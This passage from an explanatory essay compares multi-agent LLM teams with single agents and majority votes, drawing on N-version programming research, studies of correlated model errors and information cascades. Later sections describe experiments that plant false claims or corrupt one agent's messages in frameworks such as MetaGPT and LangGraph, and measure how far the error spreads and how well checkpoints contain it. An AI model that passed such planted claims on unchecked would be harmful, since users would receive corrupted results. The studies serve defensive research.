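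To match budgets, Yang and Shi counted the tokens a system wrote, including its reasoning, and based the team's limit on what a single agent had used. They left out the tokens a system read because, in their pilot, a single agent read 57 for every one it wrote. A limit that included them would mostly have penalized the team for having each agent read similar prompts.

Of the 13 combinations of model and business that passed the basic checks, the team did worse than the single agent in 12 and tied in one. In the main analysis, it scored 28 points lower on average. The rule predicted that the team would do better in two combinations, but it lost those by 13 and 22 points. With the budget limit removed, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times the single agent's typical number of tokens. The main reason to expect the team to help was that it might make fewer wrong changes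 to the database, but it did not measurably reduce them. It also ran out of budget or failed to act more often than the single agent.

This favors a single agent for customer service, but the team did worse partly because of how Yang and Shi built it. Its coordinator never saw the descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent carried out only about a quarter of the coordinator's orders for changes exactly as written. Yang and Shi designed a fix but did not rerun the full experiment with it. The tie also calls for caution, because it came close to the 45% level and the team gained 10 points there when they replaced the model playing the customer. Results varied too much between businesses for them to tell whether teams do worse as models improve.

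Tran and Kiela found a steadier pattern on questions that require linking several facts. When they ran several versions of Gemini with no limit on thinking, the single agent was usually slightly ahead of the sequential team. Both designs did better with stronger models, but the team gained no advantage. Equalizing token use was also hard. With the same limit of 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 286 thinking tokens alone and 565 as a team on questions that only the single agent got right.

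Comparing a team with one agent leaves out the third option, asking the model several times and taking a vote. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine studies to see how often a vote or another fair comparison removes a team's advantage. The advantage disappeared in 53 of the 123 cases where a team beat a single answer and the study had also measured repeated answers. Averaged over the studies, teams scored 4.2 points below baselines that used repeated answers or a similar budget. The nine studies include the experiments by Kim and colleagues, Tran and Kiela, and Jwalapuram and colleagues, so the audit is partly a reanalysis of evidence already described here.

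In a 2025 experiment on debate by Choi and colleagues, five agents answered a question, read one another's answers and answered again. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time, and the debate was right 71.5% of the time. A vote on the five initial answers, without any discussion, did better than both, at 74.7%.

The vote was also much cheaper. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates how many separate answers cost as much as a debate among *K* agents over *T* rounds, if each agent reads the others' latest answers:

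*KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*.

Here *r* is the share of a separate answer's budget used to write it rather than to read the prompt. With five agents, two rounds and *r* = ½, the debate uses the same budget as 10 + 10 = 20 separate answers. A fair test would compare the debate with a vote on 20 answers, not five.

These findings favor separate agents over debate when every agent has read the same material. Agents then get no new evidence from each other's messages, although reading them may still prompt an agent to think again. The case for debate is stronger when each agent holds different evidence. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this by dividing clues among agents. Together the debating agents had the right information, but they failed to combine it and did worse than random guessing among the four options.

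Developers of linked systems report more encouraging results, but usually on larger budgets. In *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a fairly small model with 35 billion parameters scored 40.0 alone on a finance benchmark and 50.2 with a team of agents. It also rose from 45.0 to 51.7 on scientific research and from 24.2 to 27.7 on a general test of professional work. The gain was largest in finance, as in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. But it was smallest on the benchmark where the single agent was weakest, the opposite of what the 45% rule would suggest. These are the developer's own figures, and the comparison doesn't establish that the team and the single agent used the same budget.

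Equal budgets can also favor larger teams if they are set per agent. *AgentFugue* (2026) gave every agent in the multi-agent systems it compared the same budget. This is fair when the teams are the same size, but a team of five can use five times as much as a single agent.

*Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) reports gains up to 128 agents, far beyond the three or four at which Kim and colleagues saw a ceiling. The agents, running on the small model Qwen3.5-9B, publish findings to a shared datastore and build on what others have published. Nobody assigns them jobs or waits for them to finish. The paper attributes the poor results of other large teams to agents reading one another's output without limit, which would help explain why the ceiling isn't universal. But 128 agents also do far more work than one. The result supports linked agents for a user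 who can pay to keep adding them, but it doesn't show whether one agent or a vote would do better with the same number of tokens.

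## Do separate agents make separate mistakes?

Voting on separate answers did better than debate in several of the equal-budget comparisons. But the calculations in favor of voting are based on the assumption that the agents' errors are independent. Software engineers tested this assumption in the 1980s on programs written by different people, and researchers have since made similar measurements on language models.

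### A shared cause

Each agent in the acquisition example answers a yes-or-no question wrongly 10% of the time. Suppose that 30% of those failures come from a cause that affects all three agents at once, such as an outdated database. All three are then wrong together on 3% of questions. On the other 97%, each fails independently with some probability *q*, and its total failure rate is still 10%:

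0.03 + 0.97*q* = 0.10, so *q* ≈ 0.072.

The majority is wrong whenever the shared cause strikes, and otherwise when at least two agents fail by themselves:

0.03 + 0.97(3*q*² − 2*q*³) ≈ 0.044, or 4.4%.

If the agents' errors were fully independent, the error rate would be 2.8%. Five agents lower the rate to 3.3%, but no number of agents can lower it below 3%, because adding voters doesn't fix the database. The developer has to deal with the cause, for example by giving some of the agents a different source. The 30% figure is invented, and a developer would have to measure the real one.

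### Questions that are hard for everyone

Agents can also fail together without any such event, because some questions are harder than others. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed this for *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority output.

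Let θ(*x*) be the probability that a program fails on input *x*, if we pick the program at random from all those that programmers might write for the task. Two teams that work separately both produce a program that fails on *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs gives

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

E[θ] is the average failure rate of a single program, so (E[θ])² is the rate at which two programs would fail together if their failures were independent. Var(θ) is the variance of difficulty across inputs, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. If some inputs are harder than others, the programs fail together more often than independence predicts, even if the teams never communicated.

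Take the 400 supply contracts, and suppose that 360 are clearly worded and 40 are badly drafted. Each agent misreads a clear contract 5% of the time and a badly drafted one 55% of the time, which still averages 10%. The chance that two agents both misread a contract is

0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² = 0.0325,

or 3.25% instead of 1%. The extra 0.0225 is the variance. If one agent has misread a contract, the chance that a second agent misreads it too is 32.5%, because it is probably one of the badly drafted ones.

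This model fits repeated runs of one language model well. Separate runs on the same prompt are independent, but some prompts are harder for the language model than others.

The table shows how often a majority vote is wrong under each assumption. A single agent is wrong 10% of the time in every column.

| Voters | Independent errors | 30% of failures shared | 40 badly drafted contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
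| 3 | 2.8% | 4.4% | 6.4% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 3.0% | 6.3% |
| 101 | practically 0 | 3.0% | 8.4% |

With the badly drafted contracts, five voters do slightly better than three, but adding more makes the result worse. Each voter misreads those 40 contracts more than half the time, so by Condorcet's theorem, the majority of a larger group is more likely to misread them. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, results similarly improve up to seven versions and then get worse. They also proved that voting improves on a single version, on average, as long as no input causes more than half of the programs to fail.

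Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies in real software, so they tried distributions that seemed plausible. In one of them, about 99% of inputs caused no program to fail, and each of the others caused at most 10% of programs to fail. Even with these mild differences in difficulty, the system needed 17 programs to get its failure rate below one in a billion, whereas five would have been enough if errors were independent.

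### Twenty-seven programs

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. At two American universities, 27 students each wrote a program that read simulated radar reflections and decided whether to launch a missile interceptor. They could consult any reference book but could not discuss the work with one another. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 test cases. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of another program that had already gone through several million tests.

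Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 of the million cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed together. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level.

Some of the students made the same mistake. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the programs used. Others remembered only one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. But programs could also fail on the same inputs because of seemingly unrelated faults in different parts of the code. We would expect this from Eckhardt and Lee's model, which requires only that some inputs are hard, not that the programs share a mistake.

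Voting helped a great deal in the experiment, although the results are sometimes taken as evidence that redundancy doesn't work. On average, a single program failed in about 700 cases per million, and a group of three taking a majority vote failed in about 40. If the failures had been independent, the group would have failed in about 1. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that these are averages, and that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs. A developer who picks three agents therefore can't assume that they will achieve the average gain.

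Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at UCLA, and several of his former students argued that the experiment's student programmers had worked too casually, that the testing was inadequate and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that they had followed the method Avizienis had published. Their programs were also more reliable than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates, and none of those experiments had tested for independence. A NASA group that included one of the critics later ran the same kind of test on 20 programs from four universities and again found that failures were not independent.

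Knight and Leveson had the stronger case in this argument, though they claimed only that independence had failed for one particular program. Cai, Lyu and Vouk still called the issue debatable in a later paper, *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, but Lyu had been one of the original critics.

The critics argued that a system produces a wrong result only if a majority of its versions make similar errors, since different wrong answers at least reveal a problem. Knight and Leveson replied that a program that gives no answer when it should has also failed. The critics' point matters more for AI agents than it did for missiles, because a buyer can usually wait for an answer and an interceptor can't. If three agents report three different debt figures, the final step can send the question to an accountant. The danger is that two of them agree on the same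 wrong figure, which the final step may then accept.

### Making agents differ on purpose

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the teams work in roughly the same way. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, asked what happens if a manager deliberately gives the teams different methods, such as different programming languages. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and the chance that both programs fail is

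E[θ_Aθ_B] = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the inputs that are hard under one method tend to be easy under the other, the two programs fail together less often than they would if their errors were independent.

Suppose a second agent handles the 40 badly drafted contracts as well as any others but struggles with a different 40 that are unusually long. Each agent still misreads 10% of the contracts, but both misread the same one only 0.75% of the time, compared with 3.25% when they struggle with the same contracts. If a third agent struggles with another separate set of 40, a majority vote is wrong about 2.2% of the time, slightly below the 2.8% for independent errors.

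This case is unrealistically favorable, because a developer rarely knows in advance which questions each agent is likely to get wrong. Littlewood and Miller found the best way to distribute different methods among versions in certain systems that need only one working version, but they found no comparably simple rule for a two-out-of-three vote.

Changing the input is an easier way to create differences. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ammann and Knight reran failed cases from the missile experiment's programs with slightly altered inputs. The chance of failing again ranged from 0% to 99%, depending on the fault. For agents, the equivalent might be to reword a question or reorder the contract's clauses. This could help if an error depends on the particular wording, but it won't help an agent that misunderstands the law.

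Improving agents can also make them more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how testing makes each version of a program more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. If a developer adjusts three agents' prompts until all three pass on the same sample contracts, the agents may be left with the same weaknesses, because the samples can't reveal problems that don't appear in them.

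### How similar are language models' errors?

Many developers try to make agents' errors more independent by using models from different companies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025; not the group that ran the 260-configuration experiment) measured how different such models' errors are. They used hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

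| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

The chance figures are the agreement rates we would expect if a model that errs were equally likely to pick any wrong option. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than that. In one case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two.

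They then estimated which characteristics were associated with higher agreement. Having the same developer added about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on HELM. Having the same base architecture added about 8 points on Hugging Face, the only place they could check it. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. When both models were wrong, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two average models on HELM, and 5 points more often on Hugging Face.

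These results suggest that switching to another developer's model removes only a small part of the similarity, and that the problem may grow as models improve. They show how often two models give the same wrong answer when both err, and so how often comparing their answers would fail to reveal the error. They don't show how often both models err at the same time, which Eckhardt and Lee's formula describes.

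The test may also make models look more alike than they are. Multiple-choice questions usually include a tempting wrong option, which would attract careless people as well as models. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer count as sharing an error, and this would happen most often with accurate models. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

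Mistakes may vary more between models on other tasks. The copying errors in Pushkin and Abbé's puzzle, for example, differed from model to model, perhaps because copying depends more on a model's quirks than answering factual questions does. Varying the prompts for a single model looks less promising. Kim, Garg and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues, who found that one model's output lacked variety and that changing its prompts or sampling settings did not fix this.

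### Judges with the same blind spots

Similar errors are also a problem when one agent checks another's work. A judge is likely to mark a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues used strong models as judges, which graded other models on the leaderboard questions by comparing those models' answers with their own. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company. It underestimated models better than itself because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answers were wrong.

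*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) uses a more detailed measure of similarity, which adjusts for the models' accuracy, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and accounts for the probability each model gave to every option. According to Kim, Garg and colleagues, the paper also finds that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and it studies how judges favor models that resemble them.

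In the contract example, a reviewer that misreads 10% of contracts independently of the first agent would miss a tenth of that agent's mistakes. If both have trouble with the same badly drafted contracts, the reviewer would miss almost a third. This is a reason to doubt Yan's expectation that reviewers running on the same model as the writer will cause little trouble, although a reviewer with a fresh context may still catch mistakes that came from the writer's cluttered context.

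### When everyone takes the best advice

Similarity can also do harm when agents choose from the same pool. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each want to hire one person. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own evaluator or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

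Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that a more accurate algorithm can leave both firms worse off. Their proof needs two conditions. First, when two independent and equally accurate rankings put different candidates first, the first choice in either ranking must be better on average than the second. Second, the firm that hires later must do better if the other firm used a less accurate ranking, because that firm is more likely to have left a good candidate behind. When both conditions hold, there are levels of accuracy at which each firm does best by using the algorithm, whatever the other does, even though both would hire better people on average if neither used it.

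A simplified example shows why. Suppose one of many candidates is outstanding and the rest are equally ordinary. A firm's own evaluator ranks the outstanding candidate first 60% of the time and the algorithm does so 80% of the time. Otherwise they rank that candidate too low to be hired. Each firm's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate is then:

| Choice | Firm with its own evaluator | Firm with the algorithm |
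|---|---|---|
| Both use their own evaluators | 42% | – |
| One uses each | 36% | 56% |
| Both use the algorithm | – | 40% |

Switching to the algorithm always improves a firm's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate, from 42% to 56% if the other firm uses its own evaluator and from 36% to 40% if the other firm uses the algorithm. But if both switch, each firm's chance falls from 42% to 40%. When both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second never gets the outstanding candidate, because either the first firm has already hired that person or the algorithm has overlooked them for both.

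Kim, Garg and colleagues looked for a related effect with real résumés. They simulated up to 20 firms that each picked a language model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms' preferences had been random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Some of this agreement is justified, since firms should agree to reject an unqualified applicant. But if the models all underrate the same qualified applicant, every firm may reject that person.

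The loss from a shared algorithm has a limit under fairly general conditions. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, studied hiring with any number of firms and sources of advice. They proved that when each firm chooses the source that is best for itself, the people hired are together worth at least half as much as under the best possible arrangement. The main condition is roughly that a ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. If sources can violate this condition freely, the loss has no limit.

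In the example, there is an 80% chance that one of the firms hires the outstanding candidate when each chooses its own method, and a 92% chance under the best arrangement, in which they use different methods. Rival firms may find it hard to agree on that arrangement, since each would want the algorithm, but a developer who owns both agents can impose it. For instance, two agents looking for serious problems in the company's contracts may find more if the second uses a different search method, even a slightly worse one.

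### What diversity costs

For a vote on a single question, however, a worse agent can easily do more harm than good. Suppose a developer has three copies of the best available model, each wrong 10% of the time, and 30% of their failures are shared, so the majority is wrong 4.4% of the time. The developer then replaces two of the copies with different models whose errors are independent but which are wrong 20% of the time. The majority is now wrong 7.2% of the time. Even with independent errors, the replacements would have to be wrong less than about 14% of the time to improve the vote. Weaker members similarly hurt the mixed teams in the web research experiment.

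Diversity also used to be expensive because every extra version needed its own team of programmers. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that language models have made programs much cheaper to write, so people are experimenting with many versions again. But a developer could spend the same money on testing one version more thoroughly. Littlewood and colleagues found that multiple versions were more reliable on average in every controlled experiment they knew of. Such experiments couldn't establish whether another method would be as reliable for less money.

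Keeping teams apart also has a drawback. Airbus used different versions of software in several of its aircraft, but Boeing decided against this for the 777. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing was concerned that it would restrict the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch mistakes in the requirements. If the requirements are wrong, every version will reproduce the mistake. Similarly, three agents that aren't allowed to ask questions will all carry out a badly worded instruction from the buyer, and their agreement will make the result look more reliable than it is.

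A developer can find out fairly cheaply whether a set of agents needs more diversity. Suppose two agents each misread 10% of the supply contracts, and a lawyer checks 200 of them. If the agents' errors are independent, the lawyer should find about two contracts that both misread. If the agents have trouble with the same badly drafted contracts, the lawyer should find six or seven. A sample of this size gives only a rough estimate, but it shows which contracts both agents misread, and those are the ones to test any replacement on.

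## When does an error spread, and when is it caught?

Two agents that never communicate may still make the same mistake, but neither can cause the other to make it. An agent that reads another's answer may adopt a mistake it would not have made alone, or it may correct one. In 1992, economists described a simple case in which sensible people make a mistake by copying one another.

### Answering in turn

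In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch studied people who face the same choice one after another. Each person has some private information and sees what the earlier people chose, but not what they knew.

Suppose agents take turns answering whether the main lender can demand its money back. Each agent reads the loan agreement and sees the earlier answers. Its own reading is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. If the first two agents answer yes, the third should also answer yes even if its own reading says no, because two equally reliable readings outweigh one. The fourth agent can work out that the third would have answered yes either way, so it learns nothing from the third's answer. It should therefore answer yes too, as should every agent after it. This is an *information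 cascade*, in which agents ignore their own information because the earlier answers outweigh it.

If the first two agents disagree, their answers cancel out and the third agent is in the same position as the first. (This assumes that an agent facing evenly balanced evidence follows its own reading.) The cascade therefore begins as soon as one answer is two ahead, which is also how MAKER ends a vote when the required lead is two. The chance that the agents lock into the wrong answer is

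0.3² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.155, or 15.5%.

A single agent is wrong 30% of the time. Five agents voting separately would be wrong 16.3% of the time, and eleven would be wrong 7.8% of the time. Agents that answer in turn do better than a single agent, but however many there are, they do only slightly better than five separate voters.

The difference arises because some agents' readings go unused. On average, the cascade begins after about 3.4 agents have answered. In a line of eleven, the other seven or eight also read the agreement, but they would have given the same answers whatever they found. The final consensus also looks much stronger than it is. If all eleven agents answer yes, someone who assumed they had answered independently would put the odds in favor of yes at more than 11,000 to 1, but if the cascade began with the first two agents, the true odds are about 5.4 to 1.

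A developer can avoid this loss by having each agent write down its answer before it sees the others' answers, or by having agents pass on their evidence as well as their answers. An eleventh agent that counted all eleven readings would be wrong 7.8% of the time, the same as the vote. Better evidence can also break a cascade, because a cascade rests on so little evidence. A lawyer who is right 95% of the time provides odds of 19 to 1, which outweigh the cascade's 5.4 to 1 as long as the later agents know how reliable the lawyer is.

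The model assumes that agents know one another's accuracy and draw the right conclusions from it. Language models may give earlier answers too much or too little weight, so experiments are needed to measure how much they follow one another.

### A model of one spreading claim

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how an error spreads by planting one false claim in a team of agents and recording which agents adopted it. An agent has adopted the claim if its output states the claim or relies on it, but not if it mentions the claim only to reject it. Kim and colleagues' 17.2 figure for independent agents doesn't measure this spread.

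Their model resembles models of infectious disease. Let *s*ᵢ(*t*) be the probability that agent *i* holds the claim in round *t*. The adoption rate β is the chance that an agent takes the claim from one colleague that holds it, in one round. The recovery rate δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim in one round, whether by correcting itself, checking a source or simply forgetting. Then

*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − δ)*s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − β*s*ⱼ(*t*))].

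The first term is the chance that the agent already held the claim and kept it. The second is the chance that it didn't hold the claim and now adopts it. The product over every agent *j* whose output agent *i* reads is the chance that none of them passes the claim on. If β is 0.3 and four colleagues hold the claim, that chance is 0.7⁴, or 24%, so the agent has a 76% chance of adopting the claim. The model treats four repetitions as four separate chances to convince the agent, even if all four colleagues got the claim from the same place.

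While few agents hold the claim, their number changes each round by a factor of roughly

1 − δ + βλ,

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the dependency graph, a measure of how fast something multiplies if every agent passes it to all its readers. The claim gains ground if βλ is greater than δ. In a mesh of five agents, each one passes the claim to four others, so λ is 4. In a star with a coordinator and four workers, the claim goes from one agent to four and then back to one, which multiplies it by four every two rounds, so λ is 2. The table uses invented rates, with δ = 0.2 throughout.

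| Five agents | λ | Growth per round, β = 0.3 | Growth per round, β = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer mesh | 4 | 2.0 | 0.96 |
| Star | 2 | 1.4 | 0.88 |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 |

A figure below 1 means the claim dies out. By this reasoning, a developer doesn't have to make agents immune to false claims, as long as the agents drop them faster than they pass them on.

### Why the condition fails for a chain

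The last row of the table is misleading. In a one-way chain λ is always zero, so the condition implies that no error can ever spread. Yet an error in the accounts agent's debt figure can travel through the contracts agent to the price. The appendix to *From Spark to Fire* confirms that Xie and colleagues coded the chain as one-way when they fitted the model, with an arrow from each agent to the next and none back.

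The eigenvalue condition describes the long run. If no agent passes an error back to the first, the agents eventually recover one after another and the error disappears. But a pipeline delivers its report long before that, so it is more useful to multiply the adoption rate along the chain. Xie and colleagues set up the LangChain framework as a one-way chain of four agents, and under attack its fitted adoption rate was 0.985 per step. An error that starts with the first agent then has a 0.985³, or about 96%, chance of reaching the last. The eigenvalue condition is informative only where outputs can circulate, as in a star or a mesh. Xie and colleagues describe the ratio βλ/δ as a heuristic rather than a calibrated prediction of risk.

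The evidence for the full equation is also limited. The researchers fitted it using a meaningless codeword and counted an agent as infected if its output contained that exact word. This measures copying, and no agent had a reason to correct a codeword. A close fit was likely because the model had two adjustable rates and each curve had only four points. On records of realistic false claims, the average squared error was 0.029, so the model typically missed the share of infected agents by about 17 percentage points.

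### Six frameworks and one planted error

The experiments don't depend on the model. Xie and colleagues put a plausible but outdated statement into the first agent's instructions in six widely used frameworks, with three or four agents in each team. In five of the frameworks, every agent ended up adopting the statement. In the sixth, LangChain, adoption averaged 89.2%. They ran both LangChain and MetaGPT without any flow back to earlier agents, and λ is zero for both, but adoption in MetaGPT still reached 100%.

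The teams included reviewers, but they did not stop the error. The reviewers read the same documents or conversation as everyone else, or whatever the coordinator passed to them. If all of this material was written assuming a statement is true, an agent reading it can hardly tell that the statement is out of date.

Where the error started made a large difference. In two star-shaped teams, an error planted with the coordinator spread to 100% of the team, while one planted with a worker reached only 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. The measured ratios, 10.3 and 6.3, are much larger than the model suggests, since it gives an error at the hub of a star with three workers an initial advantage of only √3, or about 1.7 times. This is probably because the model uses a single adoption rate, whereas workers follow a coordinator's instructions more readily than a coordinator believes a worker's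 report.

The wording of a false claim also affected whether it spread. A claim inserted as a plain message reached the final result in fewer than 12% of runs in all but one of the settings tested. A claim worded to fit the team's working routine got through in 77% to 100% of runs in five frameworks, but in 32% to 52% in CrewAI. LangGraph has the same star shape as CrewAI, yet its rate was close to 100%, so the dependency graph alone doesn't determine how far an error will spread. Each framework has its own way of deciding which outputs the next agent sees and how it should treat them.

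Xie and colleagues also argue that late corrections are harder because by then other work builds on the error. This is plausible, but their measurement hardly tests it. They counted the rounds of contaminated work before someone intervened, and found 1.0 when the intervention came at step 2 and 3.9 when it came at step 6. This count will rise the later someone intervenes, whether or not the correction succeeds.

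### A checkpoint for every claim

To contain such errors, Xie and colleagues placed a checkpoint on the messages between agents. It splits each message into claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. A claim that follows from the record goes through. If a claim contradicts the record, the checkpoint returns the message to its sender with the conflicting evidence and requests a rewrite. Any other claim is uncertain, and the developer chooses how the checkpoint handles it. The fastest setting lets uncertain claims through with a warning label. The balanced setting looks for outside evidence when the claim comes from an influential agent such as a coordinator, and the strict setting does so for every uncertain claim.

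| Defense | Runs free of the planted error | Seconds per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 101 | 13,212 |
| Checkpoint, fast | 89% | 150 | 20,789 |
| Checkpoint, balanced | 93% | 179 | 30,947 |
| Checkpoint, strict | 94% | 215 | 56,314 |

The paper's 32% baseline comes from agents that reviewed their own messages. In a separate test without any defense, only about 2% of runs stayed free of the error, and a task took 41 seconds. If the two tests are comparable, a team takes three to four times as long even with the fast setting.

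The 89% is also an average over very different cases. With the fast setting, AutoGen kept the error out in about 98% of runs and LangGraph in about 76%. In LangGraph's worst combination of task and attack, it kept the error out in 20% of runs.

The fast setting accounts for most of the improvement without searching for outside evidence. The strict setting, which checks every uncertain claim, raised the share of clean runs from 83% to 99% on data-analysis tasks, but it did slightly worse than the fast setting on general knowledge questions (89% compared with 93%). Checking only the influential agents' claims worked almost as well as checking everything and used a little over half the tokens.

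A checkpoint can also keep errors out by stopping the work. Xie and colleagues compared their claim-by-claim checkpoint with AGrail, an existing monitor that they set to replace any message it flagged as unsafe with a placeholder. AGrail kept the planted error out in 79% of runs, but only 11% of runs ended safely with the task complete. With the claim-by-claim checkpoint, these two rates were within about two percentage points of each other in every setting, so it seldom prevented the team from finishing.

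All these runs contained a planted error, however, and Xie and colleagues give no rate of false blocks for runs without one. That rate matters because most claims in ordinary work are true. Suppose an acquisition report contains 1,000 claims, of which 10 are wrong. A checkpoint that stops 90% of wrong claims and 2% of right ones will stop 9 wrong claims and about 20 right ones, so more than two thirds of the claims it stops will be right. The small language model that screens the claims misjudged 29% of them in a test against human labels. It passed only 2.3% of the unsupported claims as confirmed, so most of its mistakes were claims wrongly held for checking or sent back.

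In LangGraph, the checkpoint's fast setting lowered the fitted adoption rate from 0.42 to 0.07, and the share of agents holding the claim at the end fell from 80% to 18%. But the fitted recovery rate also fell, from 0.08 to zero, so the claim still grew by 12% per round, down from 65%. By the researchers' own condition, the checkpoint slowed the error without stopping it. On a job much longer than the few rounds they tested, the error might still reach most of the team.

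### Teams with a faulty member

Other experiments found that agents can correct one another's errors. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) measured how much worse a team's work became when one agent was unreliable. Without telling the other agents, the researchers either changed that agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or altered its messages after it had written them. The tasks were programming, arithmetic puzzles, translation and judging texts, and the models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both long out of date.

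| Shape | Teams | Average drop in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical: one agent above others that talk to each other | MAD, AgentVerse | 5.5% |
| Flat: agents exchange messages as equals | Camel, SPP | 10.5% |
| Linear: each agent passes its work to the next | MetaGPT, Self-collaboration | 23.7% |

The order was the same for both models and both ways of introducing errors. The sizes of the drops are less certain, because the same paper's conclusion gives 12.1% and 9.2% for the hierarchical teams.

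The agent in charge had a different job in these experiments than in those where errors spread fastest from a coordinator, so the findings may not conflict. In MAD, two agents debate a question and a judge decides. When Huang and colleagues made one debater faulty, the judge could still compare its answer with the other debater's. They attribute the hierarchical teams' resilience to having this second answer. In the star-shaped teams that Xie and colleagues tested, the coordinator itself had the wrong information and gave it to everyone. Huang and colleagues also found that corrupting the agent that gives instructions did more harm than corrupting one that follows them. MetaGPT solved 26.8% of the programming problems with a faulty programmer and 22.0% with a faulty product manager.

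Agents noticed obvious errors more easily than subtle ones. When the researchers raised the share of faulty lines in a message from 40% to 60%, three of the six teams did better, because the other agents now saw that something was wrong and asked for a correction. In one case, an agent removing a planted mistake also repaired a real one nearby. Syntax errors did less harm than mistakes in what the code was supposed to do. Syntax errors hardly affected Self-collaboration, which checked its code with a compiler.

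Huang and colleagues then tested two remedies. They told every agent that it could challenge what it received, and they added an inspector that read and corrected all messages. On programming tasks, the Self-collaboration system scored 76.2% normally and 43.3% with a faulty programmer agent. Allowing challenges alone raised the score to 70.7%, the inspector alone raised it to 74.4%, and both together raised it to 75.0%, recovering 96.4% of the loss. With no faulty agent, the system scored 74.6% when only challenges were allowed and 76.8% with both remedies, so false objections did little damage here.

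This is the best result for correction by exchange, but planted errors are probably easier to catch than natural ones. The inspector ran on the same kind of model as the programmer, so it may overlook the same mistakes the programmer does, but it had no particular tendency to make the mistakes the researchers added.

### Why debate may leave accuracy unchanged

Agents in a debate have to deal with errors that arise naturally. In *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025), a vote on five initial answers beat the debate that followed, and further rounds often lowered accuracy. On arithmetic, a vote among five copies of the small model Qwen2.5-7B was right 99% of the time. Accuracy fell to 76% after two rounds of debate and 67% after three, below the 81% for a single copy. On medical questions, however, debate did slightly better than the vote, with 80.5% compared with 79.4%.

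To explain this, Choi and colleagues model each agent as an urn of tokens, with one kind of token for each possible answer. The agent answers by drawing a token at random. It then adds one token for every answer it sees, including its own. Suppose five agents each start with six tokens for the right answer and four for a wrong one, so that each is right with probability 0.6. On average, three of the five answers will be right, and each agent's new chance of being right is

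(6 + 3) / (10 + 5) = 0.6.

In a single debate, the chance may rise or fall. If all five answers are right, it becomes 11/15, or 73%, and if only one is right, it becomes 7/15, or 47%. But its average across debates stays at 60% after any number of rounds. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a *martingale*.

After one round of debate, each agent is as accurate as before, but all five have added the same tokens, so they now tend to be right or wrong together. As a result, a majority vote among them would be right 67.5% of the time, down from 68.3% before the debate.

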